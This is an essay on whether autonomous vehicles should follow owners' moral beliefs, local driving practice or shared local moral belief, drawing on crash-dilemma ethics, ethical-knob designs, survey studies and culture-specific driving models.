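# Whose moral standards should govern autonomous vehicles: individual belief, cultural practice or shared moral belief

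## The question and the three candidate standards

In an autonomous vehicle (AV), software rather than a human makes the driving decisions for some or all of a journey. Most of those decisions are routine, such as when to brake, how far to stay behind the car ahead and when to pull out at a junction. But some shift risk from one person to another, and whoever writes the rules for those cases has to choose a moral standard to base them on. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have argued since the mid-2010s about which standard to use. One candidate is the moral belief of the person who owns the car or rides in it. Another is the way people in the area drive. A third is what people in the area believe is right, which may be quite different from how they drive.

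The philosophical literature tends to start from crashes. *The Relativistic Car* (Pölzler 2021) takes its main example from the Moral Machine, an online study that asked millions of people around the world how AVs should behave in deadly accidents. In the example, an AV's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills a boy crossing against a "do not cross" signal. If it swerves, it kills an adult crossing on a "go ahead" signal. In a crash dilemma like this one, no manoeuvre avoids a collision, and the software's choice determines who bears the risk. The boy has more of his life ahead of him, the adult has the right of way, and people disagree about which of those facts should count for more.

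A less dramatic but far more common case is an AV joining a clear motorway where the limit is 70 mph and most drivers are going faster. How fast should it go? Its choice of speed probably won't cause a death on any one trip, but the risk adds up over many trips. *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues, 2026) cites an official estimate that almost 30% of US motor-vehicle deaths in 2023 were related to speeding.

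### Three standards and three speeds

Under the individual-belief standard, the car should do what a particular person, usually its owner or passenger, believes is right. Under the practice standard, it should do what people in the place where it drives usually do. Under the shared-belief standard, it should do what most people in that place believe is morally right, whether or not they act on it.

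The motorway example shows how much these standards can differ. The numbers in this table are invented and serve only to distinguish the standards.

| Standard | What the programmer has to find out | Invented answer | Top speed where the limit is 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual belief | What the owner thinks is right | Up to 10 mph over is fine | 80 mph |
| Practice | What drivers here usually do | 70% of them drive 8 mph over | 78 mph |
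| Shared belief | What most residents think is morally right | 60% say any speeding is wrong | 70 mph |

The owner's belief is a permission. It allows both 72 mph and 80 mph, so the programmer needs a further rule, such as "go as fast as the owner thinks acceptable", to choose a speed. The practice figure describes behaviour and gives a speed directly. The residents' belief is a prohibition, so it sets only a maximum speed.

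Most people in one place can condemn speeding even though most of them speed. If 70% of residents call speeding wrong, 60% of drivers speed, and the residents and drivers are the same people, then at least 30% of them both condemn speeding and do it, for ordinary reasons such as being late for work. A car that follows the practice standard would copy the conduct that these people disapprove of in themselves.

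The practice standard is nearly useless in the case of the boy and the adult, because so few drivers ever face such a choice that there is no custom to copy. The owner may still have a view, and so may most residents, which is one reason the debate about crash dilemmas has been mostly about beliefs.

The motorway case's claim about practice holds in some countries but not in others. When NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, measured free-flowing traffic in 2015, 68% of traffic on limited-access roads such as freeways was over the limit, though only 16% to 19% of traffic, depending on the type of road, was over by 10 mph or more. In Britain in 2024, a minority of cars on motorways, 44%, exceeded the limit, according to the official *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*. The comparison is loose because the measurements are nine years apart. But if "usually" means "more often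 than not", under the practice standard an AV would speed on American freeways and keep to the limit on British motorways.

Moral belief is harder to measure. Zhang and Steinbach (2026) surveyed about 2,700 licensed US drivers for the *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*. About half said they had driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway in the past 30 days, even though 62% thought the police would catch a driver who did so. Speeding drew the least social disapproval of all the unsafe behaviours in the survey. But the disapproval question was about whether people important to the respondent would disapprove, which is different from whether the respondent thinks speeding is morally wrong.

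Steinbach and colleagues get somewhat closer with a survey of over 16,000 US drivers, in which they distinguished five mindsets. The strictest group, 21% of the sample, sees safe driving as part of being a good person. Another 16% think the driver, not the system, should decide how fast to go. In the same project's focus groups, many participants treated about 10 mph over the limit as acceptable. My invented 60% would therefore be a poor guess for the United States, and American belief about speeding is probably closer to American practice than the table suggests. The standards remain distinct, however. Drivers in the focus groups recognised a duty to obey traffic law, and described weighing what they considered moral against what other people accept and what they themselves enjoy.

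### Relativism, universalism and who is judging

Several different claims are called relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes descriptive relativism as the factual claim that societies disagree about morality deeply and widely, and that these disagreements matter much more than whatever they agree on. Anthropologists and psychologists can gather evidence for or against this claim, but some of the evidence is hard to interpret because two societies can share a value and apply it differently. For example, people in a country with icy winters may condemn a driving speed that people in a dry country accept, even though both groups have the same concern for life.

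Moral relativism is the view that moral judgements are true or false only relative to the beliefs, practices or sentiments of individuals or groups. Moral universalism is the opposing view that one true morality applies to everyone, whatever they believe or do. Descriptive relativism, the claim that cultures disagree about morality, does not prove moral relativism, since a universalist can accept that cultures disagree and conclude that some of them are mistaken.

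The disagreement makes the choice between relativism and universalism matter for cars, as Pölzler argues. Suppose most people in culture A believe the car should kill the boy, and most in culture B believe it should kill the adult. If moral truth depends on what a culture believes, the car ought to kill the boy in A and the adult in B. A universalist cannot accept both verdicts when the cases are otherwise alike. If A and B agreed, a relativist and a universalist could still give different reasons for the rule, but they might well program the car the same way.

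Relativists also differ over whose beliefs or practices count. If moral truth depends on each individual, the view (often called subjectivism) fits the individual-belief standard. If it depends on a group, the view fits the shared-belief standard when the group's beliefs determine what is right, and the practice standard when its conduct does. Pölzler uses a version in which the moral beliefs of a society or culture count. That version does not imply that each driver should have a personal algorithm, or that the car should copy local habits that most local people think are wrong.

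A further distinction is between the agent, whose conduct is judged, and the appraiser, the person or group judging it. Suppose a driver from a country where people accept driving 10 mph over the limit does so in a country where people condemn all speeding. According to agent relativism, the standards of the driver or her society apply, so she has done nothing wrong. According to appraiser relativism, the standards of whoever is judging apply, so a local resident who calls her driving wrong speaks truly, and so does a friend at home who calls it fine.

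A programmer needs one speed but now has two true judgements, so somebody has to pick which appraisers matter. Pölzler picks the society where the car is operating, not the manufacturer's, because the lives of the people there depend on the program. That reason is sensible, but it looks a lot like a general moral principle that those who bear the risk should set the rule, and appraiser relativism alone does not imply that principle.

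### What traffic law leaves open

An obvious reply is that cars should obey the law. Manufacturers will have to make AVs follow the law of each country where they operate, and traffic law already covers speed, right of way and most of what a driver does. On this view, whether to hit the boy or the adult is a legal question that can be answered without appeal to anyone's moral beliefs.

Pölzler thinks there is some truth in this but that it exaggerates how much the law covers. When he wrote, cars without a human driver had been carrying passengers in Phoenix, Arizona, for more than a year, and no law there determined whether such a car should kill the boy or the adult. Legislators could close that gap with a statute, but Pölzler also argues that traffic produces too many different situations for laws to settle them all in advance, so many of a car's decisions will always remain open. I find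 that hard to dispute, although it doesn't prove as much as one might want.

A gap in the law means that the rule must come from elsewhere, but not necessarily from the owner, the residents or the habits of local drivers.

Motorways raise a different problem, because the law sets an exact speed limit and many drivers ignore it. In the survey by Steinbach and colleagues, 49% of drivers agreed that driving with the flow of traffic was safer for them than obeying the speed limit. Drivers typically expected enforcement to begin only at 10 to 12 mph over the limit. An AV has to use either the posted limit or the higher one that drivers believe in.

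Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, designs its software to follow the posted speed limit. Waymo (2023) reported that vehicles on the streets of San Francisco and Phoenix exceeded the limit up to 47% of the time during a ten-day study, and contrasted them with its own software, though the company has an obvious interest in that contrast. When Waymo extended the service to freeways, the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that its cars might drive significantly slower than the traffic around them.

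Even this policy has an exception. Waymo's cars can exceed the freeway limit "for safety purposes in extraordinary circumstances", according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway*. Someone has to decide which circumstances are extraordinary, because the speed limit doesn't define them.

In the invented motorway case, a law-abiding car and a shared-belief car both drive at 70 mph, but for different reasons. If residents came to think that driving 5 mph over the limit was harmless, only the shared-belief car could speed up to 75.

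### Choosing a standard without choosing a theory of morality

The candidate standards correspond only loosely to moral theories. A relativist need not want cars programmed to follow local beliefs, nor a universalist want the same program everywhere. *What Is Moral Relativism?* (Harman, 1978) gives the example of Jack, who ought to drive on the left in England, and Mary, who ought to drive on the right in France. Relativism isn't needed to explain the difference, because both may be subject to a single principle, that one ought to drive on the side that law and custom designate, which requires different things in different places.

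Harman also discusses two principles that he takes from the philosopher Richard Brandt. One is that an act is right for a person if that person thinks it is right. The other is that an act is wrong for a person in certain circumstances if the moral principles of that person's society imply that it is. These closely resemble the individual-belief and shared-belief standards, except that Brandt's social principle refers to the society a person belongs to, while a car would use the society it is driving through. Harman finds neither principle very plausible. He also doubts that they are clearly relativist, because someone could propose either as a moral principle for the whole world.

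A universalist may have more ordinary reasons to consult local belief or practice, such as tolerance. Pölzler grants that a universalist could believe that AVs everywhere ought to kill the adult, and still think it wrong to interfere with societies that would rather have them kill the boy. But he adds that universalism does not require such tolerance, and cites psychological studies suggesting that universalists are less tolerant of people who disagree with them. Relativism doesn't require tolerance either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if moral truth varies between societies, then "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in some societies and false in others.

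Safety is another reason to follow local practice. If an AV driving at 70 mph caused more crashes than one driving at 78 on a road where everyone else drives at 78, a universalist who cared only about saving lives would have grounds to match the traffic. Crash data are needed to show whether it does. The fact that 49% of drivers think keeping up with traffic is safer is not strong evidence, and Steinbach and colleagues list the claim that speeding is safer than obeying the limit among the ways drivers justify speeding to themselves.

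Pölzler predicts that people will more readily buy AVs, and support laws in their favour, if the cars conform to their moral beliefs. If AVs also prevent many crashes, a universalist might tolerate a local belief she thinks mistaken in order to get the cars onto the road sooner. The prediction is plausible, but it concerns how customers and voters will behave, and it could be false whatever the truth about morality. Even if it came true, that would not show that the local belief was correct. Dignum (2017) warns in *Responsible Autonomy* that social acceptance does not always imply moral acceptability, or vice versa.

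Relativists can likewise reject programming cars by local moral belief. Pölzler does not endorse it, and he thinks that the truth of relativism would not be enough to justify it. Even if relativism were true, there would be a reason not to use such a system if engineers could not build it or a government could easily tamper with it.

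## Letting each owner's or passenger's beliefs decide

The most direct way to apply the individual-belief standard is to let each user choose the car's ethics setting, a parameter that fixes how the car weighs its passengers' interests against those of other people. This is called a personal ethics setting, as opposed to a mandatory one, which the state imposes identically on every car. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022), a book chapter that compares the two, notes that who gets to decide has been discussed much less than what the cars should do.

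### How the ethical knob works

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) presents the best-known design for a personal setting, a thought experiment in which the passenger sets a dial in the car before the journey. The simplest version has three positions. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and in egoistic mode it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers. In impartial mode, everyone counts equally, so the car does whatever kills the fewest people and uses a default or a random choice if the numbers are equal. A parent could change the setting when a child gets in.

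Three positions are enough only if the car knows for certain who will die. In real traffic, a manoeuvre carries some probability of killing someone, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns continuously. Its position, x, is the weight on the passenger's life, from 0 to 1, and a third party's life gets the remaining 1 − x. The car then compares two numbers and takes the manoeuvre with the lower one:

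- expected harm of swerving = x × the probability that swerving kills the passenger
- expected harm of staying on course = (1 − x) × the probability that staying on course kills the third party

Suppose swerving has a 0.5 probability of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 0.7 probability of killing a pedestrian.

| Knob position | Expected harm of swerving | Expected harm of staying on course | What the car does |
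|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 (impartial) | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | Swerves |
| x = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Stays on course |

At x = 0.6, the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as the pedestrian's. This fairly mild preference for oneself is enough to send the car at the pedestrian. The car's choice switches where the two numbers are equal, at x = 0.7 ÷ (0.5 + 0.7), or about 0.58.

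The number of people at risk also matters, because the car multiplies each expected harm by the number of people exposed to it. If the knob stays at 0.6 but the danger to the pedestrian rises to 0.9, a car with one passenger facing one pedestrian swerves, because the expected harm is 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for staying on course. With four passengers and two pedestrians, it stays on course, because the expected harm is 1.2 for swerving and 0.72 for staying.

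An extremely selfish setting can make the car kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a much smaller risk. In an example from Contissa and colleagues, a passenger sets the knob to 0.95. Swerving has a 10% chance of killing him, while staying on course is certain to kill a pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.095 for the passenger (0.95 × 0.1) and 0.05 for the pedestrian (0.05 × 1), so the car stays on course and kills the pedestrian. They doubt that this would be legal, and think each legal system would have to decide how much selfishness to allow. A manufacturer whose knob exceeded that limit would be liable along with the user. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings.

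### What the knob leaves out

A single number on the knob records little of what a person believes. In the brake-failure case of the boy and the adult, for example, the passenger is in no danger, so the knob has no effect. Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths in such cases, whatever its user thinks, but that rule does not help here because one person would die either way.

Their rule also overrides many people's belief that swerving into a bystander is worse than failing to avoid several people already in the car's path. The law may excuse a human driver who stays on course for that reason. Contissa and colleagues argue that the excuse no longer applies once someone has set the car's behaviour in advance, because letting the car continue is then as deliberate as making it swerve. They may be right about the law, but the knob has no setting for a user who still believes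 that swerving is worse.

Users also can't choose how the car adds up risks to different people. Suppose that staying on course gives one pedestrian a 0.9 chance of dying, and swerving gives each of three passers-by a 0.6 chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the car stays on course and 1.8 if it swerves, so a car that minimises expected deaths should stay on course. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed a rule, modelled on John Rawls's theory of justice, that compares only the risk to whoever fares worst under each option. That risk is 0.9 if the car stays on course and 0.6 if it swerves, so Leben's car swerves. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Someone who didn't know which of the four people she would be would have a 0.225 chance of dying if the car stayed on course and a 0.45 chance if it swerved. They may be right, but a passenger who sides with Leben can't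 set the knob to follow that moral belief.

A designer could add more controls, or replace the knob with a long questionnaire. Under the individual-belief standard, everyone who buys a car or hails a taxi would then have to do a good deal of moral reflection.

### Why leave it to the user?

The philosopher Jason Millar made the main argument for this approach in 2015. According to Contissa and colleagues, he argued that a technology can act as a moral proxy by carrying out a moral choice on someone's behalf. A car with a fixed setting carries out its designer's choice. Millar thinks the choice should belong to the user or owner, so designers should build in options where they reasonably can.

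Quartz's *Should your driverless car kill you to save a child* argues for this approach by analogy with medicine. Cancer patients decide whether to have chemotherapy, and doctors learn to respect the decision even if they would have chosen differently. The article applies this to the "tunnel problem", in which a car must either hit a child in the road or hit the tunnel wall and kill its passenger. A designer who makes that choice for the passenger risks what the article calls "paternalism by design".

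The medical comparison only supports letting passengers choose altruism. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, as does a passenger who travels alone and turns the knob towards altruism. But a passenger who turns it towards egoism moves the risk onto a pedestrian who has not consented, and no doctor would let a patient do that. Bracanović (2024), in *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, quotes John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. He points out that the law already overrides a driver's autonomous decision to do 200 km/h through a city centre. On Mill's principle, the state may likewise stop passengers from choosing egoism, but it should not interfere with those who risk only themselves. Taken strictly, then, the medical comparison supports only the settings from impartial to altruistic, and perhaps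 not even those when a child is in the car, since the passenger would also be risking the child's life.

Defenders of the full knob can reply that human drivers are already free to put their own lives first. Contissa and colleagues read the law as letting a driver who didn't create the danger plead necessity if he stays on course to save his own life, even if several pedestrians die. A programmer can't easily use that defence, since her own life isn't in danger. The knob therefore has a legal advantage, because it returns the choice to someone whose life is at stake.

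It is a weaker moral argument. Bracanović observes that human drivers in an unavoidable crash usually have no time to react rationally. The law can forgive a frightened person's split-second reaction without permitting everyone to plan the same act in advance. Contissa and colleagues also question whether necessity would still cover a passenger who values his life at 99 times a stranger's, so that his car will kill the stranger to spare him a 2% risk.

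Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2022 for a different control, a dial that lets passengers adjust how the car drives. Unlike the ethical knob, which would do nothing on almost all trips, this dial would matter on every trip. One political argument for it doesn't depend on passengers being right. Whether an act is wrong and how the state should regulate it are separate questions. People who all agreed that eating meat is wrong would still have to decide how to regulate butchers. Similarly, someone can have a firm view about how her own car should drive and still want the rules for everyone's cars to leave room for other views. People have different values because they lead different lives, and they should be free to act on those values within reasonable limits.

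The difficulty is deciding which limits are reasonable. How gently the car takes a bend, or which route it takes, hardly concerns anyone outside it, but the space it leaves when overtaking a cyclist certainly does. A driving dial is easier to defend than a crash knob because a regulator can leave the comfort settings free and set a minimum distance for passing cyclists, whereas every change to the crash knob shifts risk from one person to another.

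### What people call moral and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys that are relevant to where users would set the knob if they had it. Between June and November 2015, the researchers recruited US residents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. Such samples don't necessarily represent the country. The first two rows of the table give percentages, and the other rows give points on scales running up to 100.

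| Study | Sample | What participants judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Whether a car should sacrifice one passenger or kill ten pedestrians | 76% called the sacrifice more moral |
| 2 | 451 | The same choice, with 1 to 100 pedestrians at risk | 23% approved when it saved one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely they were to buy each car, imagining a companion such as a relative on board | Median 50 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
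| 4 | 267 | How to share out 100 points among crash algorithms | For a car that kills its passenger to save ten: median 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for their own |
| 5 | 376 | Whether the law should enforce the sacrifice | Average below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely they were to buy a car with and without such a law | Median 59 without it, 21 with it |

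Participants thought that cars should sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people, and they were happy for other people to own such cars, but they were much less keen to buy one themselves. On average, they still judged the sacrifice to be moral when a family member was in the car, with a mean rating above the midpoint (95% confidence interval 54 to 66).

Under the individual-belief standard, a person's answer to the moral question counts as their belief. Willingness to buy is a preference and a prediction about one's own behaviour, and people often predict that they will fall short of what they think is right. But the gap between the two answers does not prove that participants were hypocrites. Bonnefon and colleagues asked which way of programming a car was the most moral, and someone can think an act is the most moral without thinking it is a duty, such as giving away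 half their income. A participant who admired the self-sacrificing car but declined to buy it may have believed, without contradiction, that people may protect their own families. The reluctance in Study 5 to make the sacrifice compulsory fits that reading, but it fits self-interest equally well.

This is a problem for the knob, which is meant to put the user's moral belief into the car. People will set it when they buy or board the car, with their own families in mind, so the setting will probably be closer to what they say they would buy than to what they say is right. A manufacturer could avoid this by asking buyers what they believe is right and locking the car to the answer. But then a buyer who wanted to protect her daughter would be bound by an opinion she had given on a form. Locking the setting would follow the individual-belief standard but take away the autonomy that made it attractive.

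Later studies have found a similar split. Sell's (2023) master's thesis, *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles*, which argues for a mandatory setting, cites 2022 work by Joo and Kim in which people preferred that everyone else's cars minimise harm but that their own put them first.

In *People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*, Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues asked Australians which outcomes were acceptable in six crash dilemmas, but not who should decide. They explained the legal implications of each dilemma and included a random choice between the outcomes as an option. Their own opinion is that polls can help in developing the rules but cannot dictate them, and that experts should have the final say, though neither engineers nor ethicists should settle the matter alone. Studies 5 and 6 of Bonnefon and colleagues come closer to testing who people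 think should decide, and their participants were unenthusiastic about leaving it to the government. This gives some support to personal settings, but the participants were rejecting a law that might kill them, and they were not offered one that limited how far other people's cars could favour their own passengers.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that personal settings would leave everybody worse off, including the people who choose them. Pan's seminar slides on their argument, *Autonomous cars* (2022), give their example. Three people are travelling in two cars, one alone and two together, and each is equally likely to be in any position. The cars meet in a dilemma in which the people in one car will die. If both cars are set to minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If both are set to protect their own passengers, the expected number of deaths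 is 1.5, assuming each car is equally likely to lose. Each traveller's chance of dying is one in three when the cars minimise deaths and one in two when they protect their own passengers.

Why wouldn't sensible people all choose to minimise deaths, then? Take one of the three travellers, Johanna, and add a few simple assumptions to the example. Her setting controls whichever car she is in. A car either gives way, which kills everyone in it, or holds its course, and if both hold, a coin toss decides which one loses. A harm-minimising car gives way only when it carries fewer people than the other. A selfish car never gives way. Johanna's chance of dying is then:

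| | The others minimise deaths | The others are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna is selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

She is alone one time in three and shares a car the other two. Suppose she is selfish and the others are not. When she shares, the lone traveller gives way and she lives. When she is alone, neither car gives way and she dies half the time, so her overall risk of death is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Now suppose she minimises deaths and the others are selfish. When she is alone, she gives way and dies. When she shares, neither car gives way and she dies half the time, so her overall risk is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

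Johanna's risk is lower in the selfish row of both columns, so she does better by being selfish whatever the others do. The same is true for the other two, so all three choose selfish settings and end up with a risk of 1/2, when they could have had 1/3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Sell illustrates it with standard payoffs from game theory, in which each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10.

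Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should make the harm-minimising setting mandatory. A mandate would remove Johanna's option to choose the selfish setting without giving her a reason to like the required one. Sell suggests a milder remedy: higher insurance premiums or taxes for cars that use the selfish setting.

The purchase answers that Bonnefon and colleagues collected suggest that many people would choose as Johanna does. But the claim that a mandate is in everyone's interest depends on everyone being equally likely to be in each position. A commuter who always travels alone would lose all of these dilemmas under the mandatory setting, but only half of them if all cars used the selfish setting. A parent who always drives with a child on board would never lose under the mandate. The commuter therefore has a selfish reason to vote against the mandate, even though the average traveller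 gains from it.

The example leaves out pedestrians. They have no setting to choose, so they can't respond to someone else's selfish setting with one of their own. An egoistic car makes them less safe, and the objection on their behalf is about fairness and doesn't need game theory.

Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a mandate could also lead to more deaths by putting people off AVs. In Bracanović's example, which uses invented figures, AVs cut annual road deaths from 100 to 50, and harm-minimising settings save another 25. If the lives saved rise in proportion to the number of AVs on the road, a mandate has to keep at least two-thirds of buyers to match the 50 lives saved without one, because two-thirds of 75 is 50. In Study 6, the median likelihood of buying fell from 59 to 21, or to about a third of its original level. Taken literally as the share of buyers kept, that is well below the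 two-thirds needed.

It would be a mistake to take this calculation literally. The participants were imagining a product they could not buy, in a survey that described their own deaths, and Bonnefon and colleagues say that the attitudes may not last. But crash dilemmas are so rare that ethics settings would surely save far fewer than 25 lives out of 100. The smaller the true number, the fewer buyers a mandate can lose and still save lives overall.

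### Cars that have to fit together

Cars with different settings may also be bad at predicting one another. Suppose two AVs meet head-on on a narrow mountain road, and each can hold its course or swerve into a ditch. Sell models cases like this as a game of chicken. Each car gets 8 if both swerve and 0 if both hold. If only one swerves, it gets 4 and the other gets 10. Selfishness is no longer always the best choice. Holding is better if the other car swerves (10 rather than 8), but swerving is better if the other car holds (4 rather than 0), so each car has to predict what the other will do.

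If two owners choose their settings privately, neither car has access to the other's setting. If both settings are egoistic, both owners may die as a result, although each would have survived an encounter with almost any other owner's car. Sell argues that a single setting for all cars would make their behaviour stable and predictable.

Uniform moral weights are an indirect way to achieve coordination, however. The cars on the mountain road could simply follow a convention that the one going uphill has priority, which requires no agreement on how much a passenger's life is worth. Alternatively, the cars could broadcast their settings. But then people could exploit those with altruistic settings, and Sell warns that if drivers know an AV will always swerve, some of them will play chicken with it for fun. So the need for coordination is a good argument for common rules of the road, but only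 a weak one for a common setting of the knob.

### Autonomy against justice

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović considers personal ethics settings, mandatory ethics settings and no ethics settings, and rejects the first two. He makes the familiar objection to personal settings that most people would choose egoism and more pedestrians would die. He also cites some evidence from the industry, where a few carmakers announced that their self-driving cars would always put passengers first, then withdrew the statements after a bad public reaction.

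In the 2024 paper, Bracanović objects that the usual kind of mandatory setting considers only the number of lives saved. If a car can save either three passengers or two pedestrians, the setting makes it save the passengers. He thinks this violates the principle, which he takes from Aristotle, that justice treats equals equally and unequals unequally. He argues that people who take part in a social institution should bear its burdens roughly in proportion to the benefits they get from it. Passengers and pedestrians benefit differently, most obviously because the passengers get the ride, and a rule that only counts lives ignores this difference.

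One could try to repair the mandatory setting by having it consider people's qualities as well as their number. Bracanović replies that such a setting probably couldn't be built and would amount to discrimination. He concludes that no ethics setting will be generally acceptable and that engineers should focus on preventing crashes.

The last step needs more argument, because being inside the car is a different kind of fact from being old or female. A regulator could respect Bracanović's principle by fixing every knob at, say, x = 0.4, so that passengers bear somewhat more of the risk. The car would then need no information about anyone except whether they were on board. But 0.4 may not be fair either, since pedestrians also benefit if AVs make the streets safer, and most passengers are pedestrians for part of the day.

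He admits that under his preferred option, some people will die whom a setting could have saved. The option is also less neutral than it sounds, because a car without an ethics setting still does something when a crash is imminent. If every car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, all passengers are subject to one rule that they did not choose.

### Speed profiles

Drivers can already buy a modest version of Himmelreich's dial. Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a human has to supervise, offers profiles that differ in speed and in how readily the car changes lanes. One early profile, "Assertive", carried a notice that the car might perform rolling stops, passing a stop sign without fully stopping. In February 2022 NHTSA announced a recall of nearly 54,000 Teslas over rolling stops, and Tesla disabled the feature with a software update. In October 2025 Tesla released a profile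 named "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than its "Hurry" profile. NHTSA said that it was gathering information from Tesla, and that the human driver remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

The regulator had the rolling-stop option removed for everybody, but its statement on "Mad Max" put the responsibility on the driver who selects the profile. The second approach can't work for a car with no driver. If a passenger asleep in the back has chosen 80 mph on a 70 mph road, either he is responsible for a speed he isn't controlling or the manufacturer is responsible for having offered it.

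Drivers who choose among these profiles are mostly expressing preferences, not moral beliefs. "Hurry" describes someone who is late, and a driver can select it while thinking that people ought not to drive like that. Her choice would reflect a moral belief only if she picked the fastest profile she considered acceptable, and the menu doesn't require her to choose that way. The drivers in Steinbach and colleagues' survey who wanted to choose their own speed were closer to stating a moral belief, but it was about who should choose the speed, not which speeds are right.

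A team at Intel found something similar when it tested what passengers would want from fully self-driving cars. The team reports in WardsAuto that one of the most common requests was for a car that drives the way its user does, including obeying or breaking traffic laws as that user would. Such a car would copy its owner's habits, including any the owner thinks are wrong.

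## How cars are made to drive the way local people drive

To apply the practice standard, engineers have to find out how people in a whole city or country drive, rather than how one owner drives, and then build those habits into the software.

Engineers can make a car imitate local drivers. They record people driving, then train a neural network to predict from the surrounding traffic what each driver did next. If most drivers in the recordings pull out into two-second gaps, the network learns to do the same. But it has little basis for deciding what to do in a situation unlike any in the recordings.

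Inverse reinforcement learning is less direct. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, a formula that scores the car's actions, and the software learns to get the highest total score. The inverse version starts from recorded behaviour and infers a reward function that would make that behaviour the best choice. If drivers go slower to keep a long gap from the car ahead, the inferred function gives long gaps a high score. The car then takes the actions that score highest, including in situations the recordings don't cover.

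Engineers can also set parameters by hand for each region. A car might wait for a four-second gap before entering a roundabout in one city and a three-second gap in another. A regulator can read such a number and forbid it, which is hard to do with a trained network. But someone has to think of every relevant habit in advance, and drivers follow many habits without noticing them. In *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025) doubt that hard coding can handle such implicit habits.

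Transport researchers call the broader goal socially compliant driving. Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025), in *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, define it as behaving predictably and meeting other road users' expectations in situations that require some negotiation, such as merging or turning left across oncoming traffic. Their definition covers local driving cultures and both formal and informal traffic rules, but doesn't settle what a car should do when formal and informal rules conflict. An expectation in this sense is mostly a prediction. A driver can expect others to cut in at a merge without thinking it right, so socially compliant driving is closer to the practice standard than to the shared-belief standard.

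Dong and colleagues reviewed the research, starting from 1,553 search results, duplicates included, and found little work on how driving norms and unspoken signals differ between cultures. They also interviewed experts informally and surveyed researchers, technicians and policymakers about a proposed framework for developing cars that drive the way local people do. Respondents affirmed the framework's importance, which is encouraging, but their answers don't show how well a car built on it would drive.

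### An archetype and a weight

Lu and colleagues address a practical version of this gap, in which a carmaker has plenty of data from one country and hardly any from another. They define driving culture as "an informal, conventional, collective behavioral pattern" that drivers in a local community follow in addition to traffic regulations, and sometimes in violation of them.

Their method splits driving behaviour into a "driving archetype", which is supposed to capture what drivers everywhere have in common, and a weight, which captures the local culture. The archetype is a neural network. Its input is the car's speed, acceleration and time to collision in eight directions over the last four frames of data. For each possible action, it produces twelve numbers, written Ψ, that summarise what tends to follow. Later consequences count for less, by a factor of 0.9 per time step. The weight, w,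 is another list of twelve numbers, and it stays the same in every situation within one culture. To score an action, the model multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results:

- score of an action = Ψ₁w₁ + Ψ₂w₂ + … + Ψ₁₂w₁₂

An invented example with two numbers instead of twelve shows how changing a weight affects the way a car drives. The car is behind a slow vehicle and can stay there or pull out.

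| Action | Progress | Distance kept | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 0.5 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Pull out | 5 | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |

The car pulls out with equal weights and stays behind with the other pair, although the archetype predicts the same consequences in both cases. In the real model, a neural network produces the numbers, which don't necessarily correspond to simple quantities such as progress or distance.

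Lu and colleagues set all twelve weights to 1 and train the archetype on the full set of German motorway data. They then freeze the archetype and adjust only the weights, using 1.33% of the Chinese data or 2.2% of the US data. Adjusting twelve numbers takes far less data than training a whole network, which is how they reach their headline figure of a 98.67% reduction in data. Despite the method's name, the training is close to imitation, because it reduces the squared difference between the model's acceleration and the human driver's.

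The archetype may not be as universal as its name suggests. With the weights fixed at 1, the network has to fit everything in the German data, including whatever is peculiar to Germans. The split works only if twelve new weights can correct for that, and testing the model in other countries would show whether they can.

### How closely the refitted cars matched local driving

The main test uses time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit if both kept their current speed. Drivers who accept shorter times take more risk. Lu and colleagues compared each model's times with those of real drivers in 100 randomly chosen cases from China and the US. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in seconds. The local models are long short-term memory networks, a standard type of neural network for sequences, each trained only on its own country's data.

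| Model | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| German archetype, weight refitted on 1.33% or 2.2% of local data | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| German model with no refitting | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Local model, 80% of local data | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Local model, 30% of local data | 8.0 | 11.4 |

The most common times among the Chinese drivers were around 12 and 30 seconds, so an error of 1.8 seconds is modest but an error of 5.5 seconds is substantial.

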